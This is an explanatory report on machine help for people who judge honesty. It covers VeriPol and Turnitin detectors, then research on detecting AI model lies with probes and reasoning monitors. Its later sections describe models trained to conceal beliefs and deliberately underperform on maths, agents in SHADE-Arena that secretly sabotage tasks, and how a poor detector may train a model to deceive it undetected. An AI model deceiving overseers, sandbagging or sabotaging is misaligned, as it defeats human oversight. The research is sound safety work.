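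How officers chose whom to question matters more. The success rate covers only the people they questioned, and the developers do not report how many flagged complainants were not questioned. Suppose VeriPol had flagged reports at random, and an officer as good as the first one in the table had then picked out the suspicious ones. If 57% of all reports were false and every liar confessed, 75% of the people questioned would confess, not far below the pilot's 83.5%. If only 4% of reports were false, 9% would confess, and matching the pilot's rate would require a much better way of choosing suspects.

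Nobody knows what share of robbery reports are false. The police proved 3.98% of them false in 2015. VeriPol's developers suggested that the real share might be about 57%, because one especially successful department had found that many and because more than 80% of robbery cases remained unsolved. Martínez Garay objects that a robbery may go unsolved because it was quick and the victim did not know the robber. At VeriPol's tested error rates, about 93% of its flags would be correct if 57% of reports were false, but only 28% if 4% were.

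Field records also count the lies that a detector misses as true reports. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are false, a detector flags 50 of these and 50 true ones, and 40 of the flagged liars confess. Officers have no reason to interrogate the 900 complainants it did not flag. The records will then contain 40 false reports, all flagged by the detector, so its hit rate will appear to be 100% when it is really 50%. The records will also list as honest the ten flagged liars who did not confess. If the developers retrain the detector on these records, they will train it to classify the lies it missed as true.

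According to Martínez Garay, the reports labelled false in VeriPol's training data came from closed cases with evidence of a lie, in particular the complainant's admission. Lies that had fooled experienced officers were therefore not among the examples, so VeriPol may be bad at recognising the lies officers need help with. Testing it by whether complainants confess would not reveal this weakness.

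In a better trial, officers would investigate a random sample of reports equally thoroughly, without seeing the detector's scores. They would also need evidence other than confessions, such as camera footage or the location of a phone after it was reported stolen. This would take more work than questioning only the people the detector flags, but it would let researchers estimate how many lies the detector misses and how many honest people it flags.

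### VeriPol in police stations

An officer in an investigation unit, not the one who had taken the report, decided whether to use VeriPol. The officer pressed a button and saw the percentage probability that the report was false. A high score could lead to more detailed questioning of the complainant. Martínez Garay found no protocol that told officers when to use the tool or how to respond to a score. The police stressed that an officer always made the decision, but they were not monitoring how the scores influenced those decisions.

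Officers disagreed about VeriPol's value. The Valencia researchers managed to reach three, two of them only through intermediaries. One thought VeriPol was a good tool. The other two considered it unreliable, and one of them said that was why his or her station did not use it. Several officers told AlgorithmWatch that many colleagues had not received proper training. One said VeriPol might accept a report as genuine merely because it mentioned a "pocketknife".

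VeriPol processed about 84,000 reports in its first two years. A ministry source told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol flagged about one report in 20. This is hard to reconcile with the 10% false-positive rate in the published test, at which VeriPol would flag about one report in ten even if every complainant were honest. Either the police used a higher threshold than the developers had in their test, or VeriPol behaved differently on new reports. In both cases, the published error rates did not apply to the tool as officers used it.

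Police checked 49,702 reports with VeriPol in 2019 and concluded that 2,338, or 4.7%, were false. That is slightly above the 3.98% for all robbery reports in 2015, before VeriPol, and the difference is far smaller than the fivefold increase in the pilot. The two percentages cover somewhat different offences, so they are only roughly comparable. The ministry said that false reports had become less common since VeriPol's introduction. The tool may have deterred people from lying, but the numbers would also fall if officers investigated fewer suspicious reports.

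By 2022, the police were checking only 3,762 reports a year with VeriPol, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). They concluded that 511 of these, or 13.6%, were false. Officers may have started to use VeriPol mainly on reports they already doubted, so the higher share does not show that it had improved. Judges in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment could also choose whether to consult a detector, but the researchers knew which statements were lies and could compare judges who used the detector with those who did not.

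The Interior Ministry told Civio that the police had stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024 because it was not valid in judicial proceedings. This reason is curious because the police had introduced VeriPol as an aid to investigation and had always said that its score did not decide a case. The decision came about a month after the Valencia report and three months after the EU published its AI Act, but the ministry did not cite either.

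Civio began asking for technical details about VeriPol in February 2023. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release them, and the ministry responded with links to press releases. The ministry later refused to say how many stations had used VeriPol and how often it had classified a report as false. No figures have been published on how many honest victims the police questioned as suspects after a high score.

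### iBorderCtrl

The European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project that tested automated lie detection on travellers. According to The Star's *EU's lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021), a computer-generated border guard asked them questions, and software judged from video whether they were lying. The trial ended in 2019.

Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, asked for the documents that evaluated the project. The EU agency in charge of the project released one in full and another in part. It withheld many others to protect the companies' commercial interests, according to *EU*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. Breyer sued in March 2019, arguing that the public had an interest in debating such technology. He also questioned whether visual lie detection had any scientific basis.

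In December 2021, the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had not sufficiently justified some of its refusals. Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl* reports that the public was entitled to see passages on the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general, but that commercial interests still protected other parts of the documents. Breyer appealed for wider access, but the Court of Justice ruled against him on 7 September 2023, in a case summarised in De Bandt's *Breyer Case*. By then he had obtained many documents, some heavily edited, and he published them.

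The distinction between general and specific information does not suit lie detectors. A traveller who wants to contest a verdict, or a guard who has to decide how much weight to give it, needs to know how often that particular system is wrong and what kind of people its developers tested it on. General information about the reliability of lie detection does not include these details. VeriPol's developers did publish their error rates, so outsiders could notice that the tool's use in police stations did not match them.

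### AI-writing detectors in universities

Universities probably use detectors to accuse people more widely than any police force does. Turnitin, which sells software for checking students' work, has agreements with thousands of universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI*. Its AI detector estimates whether a language model wrote an essay, not whether the essay is true. The suspected deception is that a student has presented the model's text as their own.

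Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo from the university's vice provost, explains that only instructors could see the detector's output, so students could not raise a possible problem before an instructor became suspicious. The instructor could then refer the case to a hearing board, which decided whether the student was responsible.

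Turnitin puts its false-positive rate at 1% to 2%, which others dispute. The university ran 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in the autumn of 2024, and Davis estimates that even a 1% rate would have led to about 1,485 wrong flags. This assumes that students wrote all of the work themselves. If language models had written a fifth of it, the number would be about 1,190.

Davis also refers to studies that found higher false-positive rates, especially for neurodivergent students and those who speak English as a second language. An average can hide such differences. If the rate is 5% for a tenth of students and 0.5% for the rest, the average is just under 1%, as advertised, but that tenth receives more than half of the wrong flags. Students who want to cheat can run an AI-written essay through a program that makes it look more human. Davis notes that these programs are getting better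 and that detectors have mixed success against them.

Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's hearings about improper AI use ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence. The boards in those cases decided only that a flag was not enough evidence, so the share of accused students who were innocent could be higher or lower than a third. As with VeriPol, nobody checked a random sample of the work that the detector had not flagged, so the number of AI-written essays it missed cannot be estimated from the hearings.

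The university does not allow a case to rest on a detector alone, and it kept this rule after the cancellation. Whether the rule protects students depends on where the other evidence comes from. Davis cites research in which even people who were good at recognising AI-written text wrongly accused at least 4% of human authors. If such a reader judged each essay without knowing whether the detector had flagged it, and the reader's errors were independent of the detector's, both would wrongly accuse the same student 0.04% of the time. That would be about 60 of the 148,547 pieces of work instead of almost 1,500.

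An instructor who opens an essay because the software flagged it does not judge it independently. The viewers of *Golden Balls* who saw a warning first tended to follow it, and an instructor may likewise find signs of AI in a nervous student's stiff prose. The instructor and the software may also make the same errors, because both can mistake formulaic writing for a machine's. To check the flag, a university could have the essay read by someone who has not seen the flag, or look at drafts and talk to the student about the essay.

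Dropping the software does not end accusations. The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) records an instructor's objection that the university had withdrawn the tool mid-semester. The instructor believed that heavy reliance on AI was widespread and pointed out that some courses cannot easily replace written assignments with in-person exams. Without a detector, instructors have to rely on their own suspicions, and most have probably had less practice than the readers who wrongly accused 4% of authors. Davis recommends redesigning assignments, which avoids the need to detect AI but takes a lot of work.

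Other universities have made similar decisions. Davis lists six American universities, including the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington, that have banned the detector's use in misconduct cases. The University of Cape Town decided in 2025 to switch it off, and the Daily Maverick opinion piece *Turning off AI detection software is the right call for SA universities* (2025) supported the decision because of the false positives. Southampton gave up Turnitin over the use of students' work to train AI rather than over errors.

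Turnitin now says institutions are moving away from relying on detection alone. *Turnitin sees shift from AI detection to classroom use* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that the company found many educators want to know how and why a student used AI, not just whether they did. Turnitin has an interest in this conclusion because it also sells a tool that records how a student writes an assignment. Still, such a record would give an instructor something to check, which a detector's percentage score does not.

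### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not ban authorities from using polygraphs and similar tools for law enforcement or for migration, asylum and border control, but Annex III lists these uses as high-risk. VeriPol and iBorderCtrl could both fall into this category. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and accuracy, and the authorities that use the systems also have duties.

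Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

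These rules address some of what went wrong with VeriPol. A police force could hardly comply if many of its officers had no proper training and no instructions on what to do with a score. Officers would also struggle to interpret a score correctly when the published error rates do not match how the tool performs in practice.

Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. In the experiments on warnings, people who became more cautious generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. The Act also names only the bias towards relying on a system too much, but people can rely on it too little. Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges were free to overrule a useful detector and did so until its benefit was gone. Article 14 sets no minimum accuracy for the person and system together, so an authority could give a trained officer full power to overrule a detector without finding out whether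 the officer's decisions had improved.

The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including polygraphs, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products already covered by EU safety law.

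## Machine help for people who judge the honesty of AI models

Companies that develop AI models pay people to rate the models' answers. A rater may choose the better of two answers, mark a sentence as accurate or inaccurate, or read the transcript of a long task and say whether the model did anything suspicious. Developers often use these ratings in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, they adjust a model to produce more of the kind of answer that raters prefer. If raters believe a falsehood, training may reward the model for stating it.

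Like a moderator or a police officer, a rater can get advice from a machine, often another AI model. Unlike people judging human liars, developers can also measure what happens inside the model being judged while it answers and, in many cases, read the reasoning it wrote before answering.

### False answers and lies

A model that names the wrong architect for a building may have learned the wrong name from its training data. Or it may name the right architect when simply asked, and the wrong one when its instructions give it a reason to mislead the user. A fact-checker would mark the answer as false in both cases, but the model has reason to represent it as false only in the second. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false.

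To test a detector, researchers need answers that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples do not yet exist for their main concern, strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to give somebody a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling an answer as strategic deception requires a claim about the model's beliefs and aims, and that claim can easily be wrong.

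An answer that looks deceptive may be only a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and the model may have learned just a response to the name. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably not trying to fool anyone. Researchers can likewise change a model's circumstances and see whether the false answers stop when they no longer serve a purpose.

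A model that says something false may also be playing a role. In one honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the US president questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if writing a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the president that all documents were secure. The test would count this reply as dishonest, but the model may have been acting, and an actor who says something false on stage deceives nobody. The same doubt applies to a popular scenario in which the model plays a trading bot, trades on inside information and then has to report to its boss.

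Instructions may even change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They conclude that the instruction seems to have changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, Gemini was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

Written reasoning can settle some cases, because models sometimes state outright that they intend to mislead. But researchers who take their labels from the reasoning will label a deceptive response as honest whenever the model did not write down its intent. A detector that catches only the deceptions with a written intent would then look perfect.

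### Critiques, monitors and probes

A second model can help a rater by writing a critique that points out possible errors in an answer. McAleese and colleagues tested this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people and CriticGPT together did no better than CriticGPT alone. The same was true of weak judges of hotel reviews who worked with a stronger detector.

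A monitor is a language model that evaluates the judged model's written reasoning and its answer. It can be very effective when the reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, but it has little evidence to use when the reasoning is missing or innocuous.

A probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). Most probes are logistic regressions with the same formula as the older text detectors, except that each *x* is an activation instead of a word count. To collect training examples, researchers have the model respond under paired instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), for example, uses one instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and another to pretend to be a deceptive one. Training then finds weights that separate the two sets of activations.

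Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built an influential probe of this kind in 2025. According to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduces it, the probe takes as input the activations after the 22nd layer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, at every token of the response. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses caught fell to 73.2%.

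That is still far better than any text detector of human lies, but the test material included role-play and the trading-bot scenario, so it has the weaknesses that Smith and colleagues describe. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), which uses four of the same datasets, used GPT-4o to label each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive. A probe's score on data labeled this way partly measures its agreement with the labeling model.

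It is also unclear what the probes detect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes and notes that some of those described by their developers as deception probes were trained on examples suited to a lie detector. These probes learned to recognise false statements, whether or not the model was trying to mislead anyone. The style of an answer can also affect a probe. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a probe on a small model reached an AUC of 0.999 on clean data. The researchers then tested their probes on answers in eight other styles, including pirate talk and sarcasm, and tried to make the probes less fragile by adding some of these styles to the training data.

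### Lies that a model learns in training

Researchers can easily collect lies by instructing a model to lie, but safety researchers worry more about a model that has acquired a hidden aim in training and lies to conceal it. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers both instructed lies and lies that come from training. Cooney and colleagues report that probes and another common type of detector performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

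A poor result on trained models is hard to interpret, because the models may not believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed a belief that their answers denied. One model believed that the user was a woman. When the user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the model reasoned that the speaker was female and used the feminine verb form. When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew the answer but should deny knowing, then claimed to have no information. Other models avoided requests that could increase animal suffering, invented academic citations, or deliberately did badly on maths questions in English.

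The researchers asked each model about its hidden behaviour and, for comparison, about behaviours that it had no reason to lie about. They also instructed 31 open models to lie or tell the truth about trivia questions, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral instruction. They tested four detectors:

- a monitor that read the written reasoning,
- a probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,
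- a new probe that used the model's activations after the question "Did you lie?", and
- a classifier that used the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated follow-up questions.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of honest answers that the detector accepts. Guessing scores 0.5. On instructed lies, the three detectors other than the monitor had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, the new probe fell to 0.65, and the older probe and the classifier fell to about 0.5. The monitor reached 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had used only models that disclosed their beliefs in their reasoning, which the monitor reads.

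Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful as one of several tools in an audit. Newer probes may do better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes one trained on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. The new probe uses activations from six layers, whereas the "Did you lie?" probe uses one. The paper reports that the older probe had a median AUC of 0.75 on the trained models, so there was still some signal for a better probe to use.

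A detector with a high AUC can still miss many lies when its threshold is set to keep false alarms acceptably rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. A probe for falsification reached an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold was set to flag 1%. Even a 2% rate may be too high, because an agent takes many turns. If errors are independent and a task has 20 turns, about 33% of honest transcripts (1 − 0.98²⁰) will contain at least one flag.

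The agents in those transcripts ran on Gemini, but the probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same text. The probe therefore could not show what Gemini represented as false. At best, it recognised transcripts that look like falsification, which may be enough to help a rater decide what to read closely.

### People against deceptive chatbots

People seem to be about as bad at spotting a chatbot's lies as a stranger's. Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, analysed 415 completed sessions of an online game in Italian. Players read about a fictional incident, such as an offensive message sent from a festival's email account, and could ask each of two chatbots up to four questions. One chatbot was instructed to tell the truth and the other was allowed to deceive. Players then chose which one to shut off.

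Players chose correctly in 56.6% of the sessions, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple rule based on the wording of the answers was right 75.6% of the time. The deceptive chatbot tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers, but players apparently made little use of these cues. The game cannot show whether players had a truth bias, because everybody had to accuse exactly one chatbot. The deception was also role-play, so it may be weak evidence of how a model would lie for reasons of its own.

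### Evidence or a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested machine help with fact-checking, a more ordinary task. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users that high-quality raters had labelled. Their AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and rated the sentence as accurate or inaccurate. It did this 50 times for each sentence and gave the most common rating. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that rating.

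The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people without help were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of several raters was right on 80.6%. Yet people were better on the sentences where the machine was unsure. On the 280 with a confidence of 0.62 or less, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3%. If people rate these sentences and the machine rates the others, the gain over the machine alone is

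(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points,

which raises accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the figure is slightly optimistic. But a range of other thresholds also beat the machine alone.

This is complementarity, which judges of hotel reviews never achieved on average. It was possible here because the machine's confidence was a fairly good guide to when it was likely to be wrong, and because people could look things up.

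The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on uncertain sentences, each with a separate group of raters. The table shows how the main kinds of help changed the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. Without help, individual raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the machine had rated correctly and on 61.5% of the others.

| Help shown | When the machine was right | When the machine was wrong |
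|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Rose to 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Rating | Rose | No clear change |
| Rating and confidence | Rose | Fell |
| Evidence, explanation and rating | Rose to 86% | Fell |
| Evidence, explanation, rating and confidence | Rose to 84% | Fell |
| Two analyses arguing for opposite ratings | No clear change | No clear change |

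Only the search results with selected evidence clearly improved accuracy overall. Raters who saw them were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67% to 69% without help, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Explanations and ratings helped more when the machine was right, but they also led people to repeat its errors. Lai and Tan's shaded words had a similar effect on judges of hotel reviews. Unlike a shaded word, a quotation from a website lets a rater check whether it supports the claim, and it may be useful even if the machine drew the wrong conclusion from it.

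Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with this kind of help and again took the majority. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may be due to practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, individual raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%, and routing uncertain sentences to them gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. By then, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the machine's full analysis with its rating and confidence made raters less accurate. An organisation would therefore have to keep testing whether the help it gives raters improves their accuracy.

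The raters judged whether sentences were true, not whether Gemini was lying. A search can show that a building had a different architect from the one named, but not what the model represented as true. Better fact-checking would still catch many lies, along with honest mistakes, but it would miss a model that hides its knowledge of the user's gender, because what the model knows isn't recorded on any website.

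### Assisted raters on deception tasks

Two studies from 2026 included tasks on which raters had to decide whether a model was behaving deceptively. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-5-mini 1,886 items, 306 of them from three datasets on deception. Excluding one task that was too easy for the model, routing some items to people raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On the deception datasets, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones (AUC of about 0.5), so it could not be used to choose which cases to give to people.

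Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the items where the model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. In the second kind, the model split each item into subtasks and left the uncertain ones to people. This did not help with deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model might produce subtasks about gardening advice but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

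On these tasks, people were good at recognising social manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage within routine work. If raters knew which kind of case they were reviewing, they might know when to trust their own judgment.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 3,957 items and 416 raters. Its eight datasets included 464 items from *Liars' Bench* and 106 transcripts from SHADE-Arena, in which some agents secretly sabotage their task. Some raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, each with a reason. Others worked through subtasks that Gemini 3 Flash had mostly filled in. The table shows accuracy on the test items, using the majority answer of three raters wherever people took part.

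| | *Liars' Bench* | SHADE-Arena |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sonnet alone | 46.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemini alone | 42.6% | 71.7% |
| People alone | 46.9% | about 61% |
| People with Sonnet's possible answers | 42.0% | 66.0% |
| People with Gemini's subtasks | 48.0% | 71.7% |

On SHADE-Arena, people with machine help were no more accurate than the better model, and the differences are small for a sample of 106 transcripts. On *Liars' Bench*, every person and model in the table scored below 50%. The question was whether the last message from the model being judged was deceptive, so always giving the more common of the two answers would have scored higher than any of them.

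Offering raters an alternative did not help much either. When Sonnet's preferred answer on *Liars' Bench* was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one. They did not know which answer Sonnet preferred. Either Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer were more persuasive, or these cases fool both people and models.

The groups in this comparison may have differed in skill, because Shi and colleagues collected the ratings for each kind of help in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned participants at random. Results also vary between studies that use the same material. Xu and colleagues, who used different raters and a different interface, found that the majority judgment of their human raters on SHADE-Arena was right only 42.2% of the time.

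### From human lies to model honesty

No experiment described here had the same judges assess comparable statements from people and from models, so whether truth bias carries over from people to models is largely a matter of inference. Truth-default theory suggests that it does, since most chatbot answers are honest. But a rater whose job is to find faults may start out more suspicious than a reader of hotel reviews.

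The trading-bot reports in *Liars' Bench* provide a little evidence. Shi and colleagues found 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive and unaided people judged correctly, but only two that people called deceptive and Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed, while people caught none that Sonnet missed. People were more inclined than Sonnet to believe the reports, and in this set they were usually right to do so.

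In experiments that Markowitz and Levine describe, by contrast, older chatbots labeled almost every human statement true, even with a prompt meant to make them suspicious. A machine's bias can evidently change with the model and the material. Raters would miss more lies if their helper tended to label statements true, and would probably make more accusations if it tended to label them false, as judges did when they saw von Schenk and colleagues' detector.

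Low base rates are probably a problem with AI models too, but this is also an inference. Nobody can say what share of a model's everyday answers are deceptive while the labels are in doubt. If the share is small, most flags will be wrong, as they are for a detector of human lies.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people reject a machine's accusations partly because accusing someone can have bad social consequences. This reason probably applies less when the accused is an AI model, since few raters are likely to worry about hurting it. They might then accept a detector's accusations as readily as its acquittals, and so reject fewer false accusations.

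The weekend-plan experiment, in which an accusation cost the writer money, gives an idea of how much this could matter. Judges who saw the detector's verdict without asking followed 40% of its accusations and 87% of its acquittals, and they would be expected to accuse about 66 of 255 honest writers. If they had followed 87% of the accusations as well, the number would have been

120 × 0.87 + 135 × 0.13 = 122.

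This is an upper estimate, because people also tend to believe what they are told when an accusation would harm nobody. Researchers could test the idea by showing judges the same text with the same "deceptive" verdict, and telling half of them that a person wrote the text and the other half that a model did.

There is better evidence that raters and their helpers make the same errors. Even without help, Shi and colleagues' raters tended to fail on the items that Sonnet got wrong. The raters' majority was right on 62.5% of all items, and Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right and Sonnet wrong on 22% of items (0.625 × 0.347). The actual share was 12.7%.

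With help, people's errors overlapped more with the model's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they saw Sonnet's possible answers. With that help, they could have corrected Sonnet on only about 7% of all items (0.347 × 0.206). On questions that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when they saw Gemini's subtasks. The size of these effects is uncertain because assignment was not random, but Jain and colleagues also found that showing raters the machine's rating along with other information led them to repeat the machine's errors. Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for a verdict before they see any advice.

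These experiments measured the overlap between the rater and the helper. None directly tested whether a helper shares the blind spots of the model under judgment, so that both find the same falsehood believable, though this is plausible when the two come from the same family. Even models from different companies make similar errors. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. A person may therefore be more useful than a second model, even a more accurate one, for catching what the first model misses.

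The last difference from human lie detection is that developers can train models on the ratings. None of the studies of assisted raters did this, so what follows is inference. Suppose that ten answers in 10,000 are deceptive and a developer penalises every answer that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe flags. At its corrected error rates, the probe would flag about seven deceptive answers and 100 honest ones, so more than nine in ten penalties would fall on honest answers.

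If these false flags were random, they would mostly add noise. They do more harm if the detector flags some kinds of honest answers more often than others. Let *c* be the penalty for a flag, and let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the false-positive rates for two kinds of honest answers. On average, training then favours the second kind by

*c*(*f*₁ − *f*₂).

The deceptive chatbot in *RogueAI* gave shorter and more hedged answers than the truthful one. A detector that had learned this pattern might flag 5% of honest answers that admit uncertainty and 0.5% of those that sound sure. If each flag carried a ten-point penalty, the model would lose an average of 0.45 points more for honestly admitting uncertainty than for giving an honest answer that sounded sure, so training would push it towards sounding sure even when it was uncertain. More generally, training with an accurate detector may make a model more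 honest, but training with a poor one may teach it to deceive in ways the detector misses.

A developer could reduce the false penalties by requiring a person to confirm each flag. For the trading-bot reports, penalising only those that both Sonnet and unaided people called deceptive would have avoided 31 of Sonnet's false flags but missed four deceptive reports that Sonnet caught. That is worthwhile unless missing a deceptive report is at least about eight times as bad as penalising an honest one. This approach depends on raters who have not seen Sonnet's verdict.
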